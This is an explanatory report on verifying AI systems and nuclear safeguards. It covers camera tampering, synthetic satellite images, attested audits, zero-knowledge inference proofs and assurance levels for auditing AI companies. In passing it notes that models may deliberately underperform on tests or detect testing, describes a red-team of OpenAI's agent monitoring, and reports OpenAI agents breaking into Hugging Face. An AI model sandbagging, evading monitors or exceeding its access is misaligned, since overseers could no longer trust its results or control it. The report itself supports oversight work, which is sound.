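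Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often covers each plausible removal route with two devices, such as a camera and a seal, chosen so that no single trick or fault can defeat both. If each device independently missed 5% of attempts, only 0.25% would get past both. Radiation detectors are a good second device because an operator who hides a moving fuel container from the camera also has to stop the detector from registering it.

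The operator still declares what was moved and when, but inspectors check these declarations. Operators also own some of the equipment, such as a network of 142 neutron detectors at one plutonium plant. The agency has to take extra steps to authenticate that network's readings.

This design is expensive and slow to replace. The agency repeatedly looked for commercial cameras that met its requirements but found none it could use without costly changes. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi wrote in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (2016) that the current technology dated from around 2007 and that the agency would need new cameras from 2025. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had almost finished switching to the current cameras. Because so many places use the same design, a single undiscovered flaw could affect most of the network.

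### What remains exposed

The camera's signature does not protect against a staged scene. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that the camera would sign a photograph placed in front of its lens like any other scene. Synthetic media could make this trick more convincing than a still photograph, because a screen could show a generated scene in which the lights go on and off and workers walk past.

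The operator would have to put the screen in place between pictures, and a ten-minute interval might give him time. A second camera with the first in view makes this much harder. In 2011 the agency was also developing a laser range finder for its cameras, which could reveal that an apparent far wall was a screen 30 centimetres away.

Baldwin and colleagues proposed shining coloured light onto the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that it appears in the pictures. In a laboratory test, they sent the image to a safeguards camera along an optical path about two metres long and used lamps of four wavelengths. A blue spot was clearly visible on a toolbox, even in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated the check. If each lamp could be on or off, each picture would have one of 16 combinations, and footage prepared in advance would match ten pictures in a row by luck about once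 in a trillion attempts. But a screen that detected the light and added it to the fake scene quickly enough could still pass the check, and faster video generators make that more plausible than it was in 2014.

Somebody could also tamper with a camera before the agency receives it. An altered chip inside the sealed module could sign false pictures or leak the key. The agency has independent experts look for weaknesses in its seals and unattended monitoring systems, and *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) mentions outside assessments of suppliers. These measures reduce the risk, but nobody can examine every chip in every camera. An attacker would also have reason to steal the agency's own certification key, which could be used to make a false camera look genuine.

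The simplest way to defeat a camera is to remove it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Reports Point to Reinstallation of IAEA Surveillance Cameras in Iranian Nuclear Sites* says Iran removed the additional cameras installed under its 2015 nuclear deal in stages. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access to the affected sites, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The following month, the IAEA stopped all its on-site verification work in Iran. Better camera design would not have prevented this, but the operator can't present missing pictures as evidence that nothing happened.

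No synthetic image is publicly known to have fooled an IAEA camera. The agency reported that its cameras, detectors and electronic seals failed in fewer than one in 1,000 uses in the year to June 2025, but this measures reliability, and a camera filming a screen would count as working. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency asks for outside help to quickly detect breaches of its unattended equipment, especially those made possible by new technology. The request suggests that the agency doesn't consider the problem solved, though it isn't evidence of a breach.

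### Synthetic satellite images

The agency also uses commercial satellite images, which can show activity at places its inspectors have not visited. These images don't come from the agency's own sealed cameras, so it has to trust the companies that supply them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks of AI in this field.

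Researchers have shown that such images can be made. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how a team led by the geographer Bo Zhao trained software on satellite images of one urban area until it learned their typical features. The team then applied those features to a map of a different place, producing a picture of a cityscape that didn't exist. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) notes that ordinary editing software can also alter a real image.

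*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applied text-to-image generators to nuclear verification. The researchers varied the season, surroundings and time of day to test how easily a user could control the result. A forger would need this control because an analyst would doubt an image with snow in July or shadows pointing the wrong way. The forger would also have to keep the buildings consistent across images, because analysts usually compare several images of a site.

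A forger therefore has to do more than make a convincing image. The agency can choose images directly from a supplier's online catalogue, so the forger would have to get the fake into the catalogue or alter an image on its way to the agency. Images from other satellites could also expose the fake. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) notes that some groups of satellites can photograph the same place again within 20 minutes. If a fake missile site appeared in one company's image but not in another's taken an hour later, people would not believe it for long.

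Journalists and independent analysts are easier to fool, especially if they receive an image through social media. They can check it against a picture of the same place from a second company, but they may not want to pay for one or wait for clear weather. A second picture also helps when a government is caught building something and dismisses the genuine image as AI-generated.

### Proposals for AI data centres

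Some researchers want to monitor AI data centres in a similar way, so that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone has moved AI chips or interfered with other monitoring equipment. It also proposes checking buildings for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared computers. The nuclear agency already makes similar checks with a laser scanner, which maps a room in three dimensions so that inspectors can compare it with the building plans.

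*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that inspectors would install their own cameras and point them at the chips. It proposes monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre, mostly with existing fences and cameras, and estimates that this could be ready in under two years.

Buying suitable cameras may be harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the nuclear agency's cameras as ideal, but they are not on sale. It suggests a commercial security camera with a chip that protects cryptographic keys, although the researchers could not establish whether the camera records its location or the time in its pictures. Without a trustworthy timestamp, an inspector can't easily detect replayed footage. The camera also turns, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody could point it at a wall.

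Other proposals rely on records from the computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant chips that report on their own use. The reports could go into a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an outside body could detect changes to earlier entries by keeping only the latest hash. Entries could still be false from the start, so inspectors would also have to check the hardware, for example by comparing serial numbers with a register and opening a random sample of machines.

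Short-notice inspections need the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. If a company ran a forbidden project for 30 days, four visits on random days of the year would have only about a 29% chance of coinciding with it:

1 − (335/365)⁴ ≈ 0.29

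Twelve visits would raise this to about 64%. Cameras and seals help because they can reveal what changed between visits.

Inspectors would also need permission to enter. The nuclear agency didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A model for AI inspections may be needed more quickly.

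### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Nuclear material leaves physical traces. A speck of natural uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure its composition. An inspector who wipes a surface may therefore find evidence of undeclared enrichment. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no such particles, and the computer's owner can delete the files.

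Cameras also show less in a data centre than at a nuclear site. They can record a fuel container leaving a pond, but chips look the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Somebody can also copy the finished model over a network without moving any hardware. A data centre has more innocent activity to sort through, too. The nuclear agency finds cameras most useful in stores where little happens, whereas technicians in a large data centre regularly replace faulty parts, and any replacement could hide a swap.

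Electricity use is a partial substitute. Inspectors can calculate a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water, and a figure above the declared power may mean that the operator has made plutonium. A data centre's power use similarly gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the estimate is difficult where a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI and other chips. Even a perfect estimate of the total wouldn't show what the computing was for. A company that declared 60% of its computing for customers and 40% for permitted research could use that 40% for a forbidden project without changing its electricity use.

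Cameras and seals are better suited to narrower tasks, such as showing that nobody has opened or replaced the computer used for a safety test. To find out which model and test the computer ran, an auditor needs evidence from the computer itself, such as a statement signed by its hardware (an attestation).

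## Attestable Audits, a design for safety tests that outsiders can check

Attestations could make safety tests easier to check. An AI company won't hand over its model, because anyone with a copy could use it without paying, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, because the company could train the model to pass them. The public sees neither and has to trust the reported score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test on sealed hardware that neither side can look into. The test would then be a verifiable evaluation, which means others could check the result without taking the company's word for it.

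### Sealed hardware and signed statements

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts whatever the environment keeps in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. This lets people process secret data on a computer rented from somebody they don't fully trust.

They still need to know which software is running inside. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of that software, much as a signing camera does with a photograph. It signs the hash with a secret key designed to be impossible to extract, and the signed statement is called an attestation. A reader can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then build the published source code on another computer and see whether the resulting program has the same hash. If somebody had secretly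 added a line that halved every count of harmful answers, the hashes would differ.

An attestation can also contain a public key. The environment creates a new pair of keys each time it starts, and the private key never leaves the environment. A company that encrypts its model with the public key therefore knows that only this environment, running this software, can decrypt it. The auditor can encrypt the questions the same way.

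### From the full model to the user's answer

Sealed environments have limited memory, so the company may have to compress its model first. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. If the company did this privately, nobody else could tell whether the small model came from the large one. Under the protocol, the company sends the encrypted full model to a sealed environment, which compresses it and hashes both versions. The environment then returns the compressed model, also encrypted, and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes.

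Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that will mark the answers. A new environment starts and publishes its attestation. After checking it, the company uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The environment runs both in a sandbox so malicious code hidden in either upload can't interfere with the measurement. It releases a single overall score and publishes a signed statement to a public log, linking the model, the test and the score. It then shuts down.

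Anyone who builds this should check what the signature covers. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as covering the score, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately, so somebody could alter the score without invalidating the signature. The log should also record when each audit starts. Otherwise a company that controls the machine could stop any run that was going badly and publish only the best one.

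When a member of the public later uses the model, a third environment downloads the signed statements from the log. The company loads its model into this environment, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. The user's software checks the attestation and sends an encrypted question. The environment returns the answer with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the audit score.

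The user can keep that statement as evidence. If an audited model explains how to make a poison, the company can't dismiss the user's copy of the conversation as a fake, because the signature shows that the model produced it. The hash check also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer loading the wrong version of a model.

### What the prototype scored and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, sealed environments that Amazon rents out through AWS, its cloud service. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke offensive replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on a processor outside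 an enclave and the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. They report speed and cost per token, which is a word or part of a word.

| | Sealed processor | Unsealed processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
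| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per million tokens | $58.00 | $26.10 | $1.20 |

Sealing the processor made little difference to the scores. The lower results on the first two benchmarks probably come mostly from compression, since the unsealed processor scored lower too. The multiple-choice gap may be smaller than it looks, because the table may compare scores counted in different ways. The paper gives a second figure of 54.6% for the GPU, and one of 57.4% for the sealed processor when unreadable answers are left out. The sealed processor and the GPU differed by one toxic reply in 500.

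A million tokens would take about 6.3 days in the sealed environment, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU, and cost 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost ratio as 21.7, but in their table that figure matches the unsealed processor. Sealing reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large. The rest of the difference in time and cost comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

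The $58 hardly matters for an audit, since an auditor who charges $200 an hour earns that much in less than 20 minutes. The delay is also manageable, because the auditor can split the questions among a hundred environments and finish in about an hour and a half for roughly the same total price.

The added time and expense matter much more for the last stage of the protocol, in which every user talks to a sealed model. A 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes instead of a second and a half. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would pay $58,000 a day instead of $1,200.

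### Sealed GPUs

Sealing the GPU itself would remove most of this penalty. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that the overhead would fall to as little as five times the cost of an ordinary GPU, or about $6 per million tokens, but they did not test this. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has a sealed mode, and its 80 gigabytes of memory could easily hold the prototype's model without compression.

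The largest models are harder to audit because they run on many GPUs at once. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described sealed GPUs as suitable for checks that fit on a single chip, but said they still needed research before regulators could rely on them more widely. It noted that the sealed mode did not yet cover several GPUs working together, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. That claim came from an earlier paper and may already be out of date. A company can also run its models on other makers' chips, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that attestation from confidential GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

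### Which falsifications a signed score prevents

If the signature covers the score, nobody can alter the score unnoticed, and a company that had a cautious model audited and then served a cheaper one would fail the hash check. Somebody still has to verify the signature, preferably with software, because anyone can fake a screenshot of a successful check.

The hash of a model doesn't cover everything that affects its answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from a deployment, which also has hidden instructions and access to tools. A company could instruct an audited model to be less cautious without changing its weights. The attestation would have to cover those instructions too, and the auditor would have to test the model with them in place.

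A genuine score can also come from a poor test. According to Schnabl and colleagues, only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are attempts to make a model break its rules. That would be about nine prompts in 500, so a model that produced toxic answers to all nine and to no others would have a toxicity rate of just 1.8%. Because the questions are secret, the public has to rely on the regulator to notice such weaknesses. The auditor could publish the questions after retiring the test, and anyone could then check that they match the hash in the log.

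The signature also wouldn't reveal a model that underperforms on purpose, for example by pretending not to know how to write malicious software. As Otsuka and colleagues note, a sealed environment runs whatever code it receives. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the model may still recognise that it is being tested. The design also releases only one overall score, so nobody can read the answers for signs that the model was holding back. An auditor could have the environment release a random sample of answers, but that would expose some of the questions.

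### Trusting the hardware vendor

Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware. If leaked or misused, that vendor's signing key could produce valid signatures for tests that never took place. In the prototype the vendor is Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so a sceptic might want another vendor's signature on an audit of Anthropic's models.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off but secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An attacker would need flaws in both systems to make them report the same false score, and the chance of that is 1%. Stealing the model or the questions would take a flaw in only one,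 and there is a 19% chance that at least one system has a flaw.

Researchers have exploited such flaws in sealed environments by watching how the encrypted memory changes, interrupting the processor at chosen moments, and making two addresses lead to the same physical memory. An attestation identifies the software version, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

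A machine's owner is in the best position to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop people with physical access, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's sealed mode protects against. An audit would be safer in a building that the company under review doesn't control.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

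A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, while keeping the model secret. The person checking the proof doesn't have to trust a chip.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables A and B, each with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, takes 64 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed result C, a verifier can pick a random column of 4,000 numbers, r, and test whether

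A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 48 million multiplications. If C contains a mistake, it will almost certainly fail the test. Some proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number of about two billion, in which case a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion attempts.

Real systems use more elaborate tests that also cover the steps between the multiplications. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It must also commit to the intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors the test would miss. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks so the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

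These proofs were extremely slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 in a test with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes a verifier about 17 seconds to check.

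The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's figure includes the tokens in the prompt. Solberg (2026) also notes in *Sable* that each FlashProve proof checks only one new token by default. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices between words and the point at which the model stopped. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.

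At that rate, proving a million tokens would take about 6.3 hours and cost about $16. The sealed processor in the Cambridge prototype cost more, for a model a quarter the size, although Sable's total again includes prompts. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so the system is currently meant for models whose weights are public.

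### Whether the proven model is the one in use

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations made by a version of the model that uses whole numbers. AI companies normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step, so the same question can give slightly different results depending on the order of the calculations. On a standard set of texts, Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so a proof about the whole-number version is not quite a proof about the original.

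A company can avoid this problem by serving the whole-number version to its customers, and auditors would then have to test that version too. Solberg found that converting two other models changed their accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that conversion has as little effect on refusals of dangerous requests.

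Song proposes leaving the company's normal system unchanged and checking random parts of its calculations afterwards, allowing for rounding. The proof would then apply to the model that customers use. But at its default settings, the scheme is guaranteed to catch a company only if at least half of the calculations, weighted by the computing they require, or half of the generated tokens are wrong. Stricter settings need more checks. The scheme is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

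Proving every reply would still take a lot of computing power. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of an efficient ordinary system, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load. A service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need roughly 72,000 more to prove every reply, but only about 720 more to prove one in 100. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of replies, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Someone outside the company would have to choose which replies to check after the company had sent them. Otherwise, the company could behave honestly only when it expected a check.

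Proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but not the need to trust the software. The FlashProve team verified its protocol with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but does not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Like an attestation, a proof also doesn't show whether the test is poor or the model deliberately underperformed.

### Use by laboratories and regulators

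Anthropic has researched both methods. In 2025, it and the security firm Pattern Labs described a system for processing encrypted user data on servers whose trustworthiness can be verified. According to noze, a chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and another computer releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch". FlashProve is also a prototype, and its published tests used Meta's model instead of Anthropic's Claude.

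Apple has taken a related idea further with Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs AI requests from Apple devices and lets outsiders inspect the software on its servers. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to it, but Apple's service is meant to protect users' data and doesn't certify safety scores.

No laboratory appears to publish attested safety scores or zero-knowledge proofs for its main commercial models, and it is unclear whether any regulator has accepted either kind of evidence. Companies may still have their own reasons to adopt the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proving which model is running would also help developers detect tampering by insiders, and describes this use as feasible with current methods.

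According to noze, the evidence a company can show an auditor from a system in commercial use is, for now, usually a log. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for other businesses, logs requests only if the customer has switched logging on.

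## Independent audits of AI companies at four levels of assurance

An auditor who gets little more than a log from an AI company has to trust the company, and readers of the audit need to know that. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves and what the audit could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

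Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could benefit if audits became standard. The lead author founded AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

The proposed audits cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A company may guard its public chatbot well but run a more dangerous model internally with fewer restrictions. It may also loosen a safety filter a week after the audit ends, or protect its public service but store the model itself carelessly.

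### What each level can detect

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, plus samples of logs and records of computing use | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
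| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests one system, reads documents that the company provides and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its other documents. For example, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the audit can't show whether staff follow the written policies or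 whether the company has undisclosed systems. Fake AI-generated minutes of a safety meeting would probably go undetected unless they contradicted something else in the file.

An AAL-2 auditor relies more on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that customers get the same model that was tested. This can expose negligence, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined. The auditor might report that the company's test results were reproducible and that staff had followed the release procedure. But the auditor still assumes that the areas examined are representative and that the company isn't lying, so a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud could go unnoticed.

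AAL-1 and AAL-2 are therefore much better at finding mistakes than at finding deliberate fraud. A company that forges evidence competently has a good chance of passing either.

At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, and read internal messages about safety as staff write them. A forger would have to keep false records consistent with all of this for years. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the records of computing use are good enough. The auditor could then state that no hidden run had exceeded an agreed size. The audit could still miss deception that involved altered chips, collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring equipment.

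Only AAL-4 is designed to withstand a determined, well-funded deceiver. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and try to defeat their own verification methods. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. The auditors could determine, for example, whether a company had kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks, even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level of confidence to rely on a safety agreement. A new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still defeat an AAL-4 audit.

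The cost figures are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and the one for AAL-4 looks low. Three teams of ten people at $300,000 per person would cost $9 million a year, excluding equipment. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon, and Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote the paper.

Stating an audit's level of assurance should help prevent a misunderstanding common in finance, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. But a company could still advertise that it had passed an independent audit and mention the level only in a footnote.

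### Where recent assessments fall on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The AAL-1 label fits, though three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the classification is partly a self-assessment. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of review takes little effort and checks material that outsiders can't see.

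In 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR published the results in October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The exercise belongs at AAL-1. Although the researchers had deep access, which is more typical of AAL-2, they studied only one safeguard rather than the whole company, and three weeks is a normal length for an AAL-1 audit, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months.

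The researchers found several weaknesses, and also that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for successful behaviour, when they started. An auditor who could only send questions to a finished model would probably have missed this. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The findings described the system as it stood on 21 July and were published three months later.

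No company appears to have published an audit that fully meets the description of AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to be feasible by mid-2026. Some may have taken place in private, since evaluators often work under confidential contracts. But a confidential audit does little to help outsiders decide whether to trust the company.

### Who pays the auditor and who audits the auditor

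An auditor who depends on the company for money or future access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they consider this insufficient because the company could still decline to rehire an auditor who wrote a harsh report. For AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

Audits could be funded by an insurer, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy or the businesses that buy AI services. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that won't cover a risk has little reason to pay for an audit of it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding arrangement, but they wanted progress on the question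 by the end of 2026.

The best evidence on whether companies should choose their own auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. AI models are also harder to measure than pollution. Still, the result is a strong reason not to let AI companies choose their own auditors.

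An auditor paid by the companies it audits can depend less on each one by having many clients. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees as a threat to independence. AI has so few leading companies that this is difficult to avoid. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. Consulting for the same companies would not solve the problem, because the auditor might have to judge its own advice.

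Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. The proposal bars lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. It also requires a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. But many of the people who understand these systems best have recently worked for the companies and still own shares. As a compromise, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job on a larger audit without leading it.

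A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the auditors. The United States created that board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. Several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to control the body.

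No such body exists for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the auditors under a recent White House agreement. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter accreditation could help it against competitors, but the question is a good one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the way Anthropic lets outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight.

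### What laws and pledges require

The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, separate from its code on labelling. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they can't find any. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026.

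California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that companies design their own methods of managing risk and publish the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. Companies must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models, but they do not have to hire any. SB 53 has inspired a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

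Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, advised lawmakers on the bill's wording. The law is new, so the first audits under it are presumably still to come.

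Illinois has made audits compulsory before other states have decided who is qualified to do them. California passed AB 1405, which creates a public register of auditors and forbids unregistered people to offer AI audits, and SB 813, under which working groups will develop standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

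The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, six companies signed an accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to introduce internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess them, and set up a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

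In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who starts promptly may therefore have little to judge the company against except its own plans.

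The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

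None of these laws and pledges appears to specify an assurance level. A company could keep its promise to the White House with a three-week AAL-1 audit, which would probably not detect a competent forgery.

### Objections and replies

Cost is a serious objection for small companies but not for large ones. A start-up that can't spare $300,000 might decide not to release its model, so Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to choose carefully which companies need an audit. The largest AI companies are spending many billions of dollars on data centres, and even an audit costing $10 million a year would be 0.1% of $10 billion. Delay may worry them more than the fee, because a company that waits for an audit could lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applies to all of them would reduce that disadvantage.

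Companies also fear leaks. An auditor with full access could copy a model worth billions, and every new account or connection gives attackers another possible way in. Someone could also impersonate an auditor, so staff need to verify unexpected requests through a separate channel.

Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's premises and computers. Equipment that sends data in only one direction would let them monitor a data centre without being able to send commands into it. Sealed test environments could protect both the model and the auditor's questions, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such system only on small models not in commercial use. Companies can also divide the most sensitive information among several auditors, but an auditor who sees only part of the evidence is less likely to notice that two records contradict each other.

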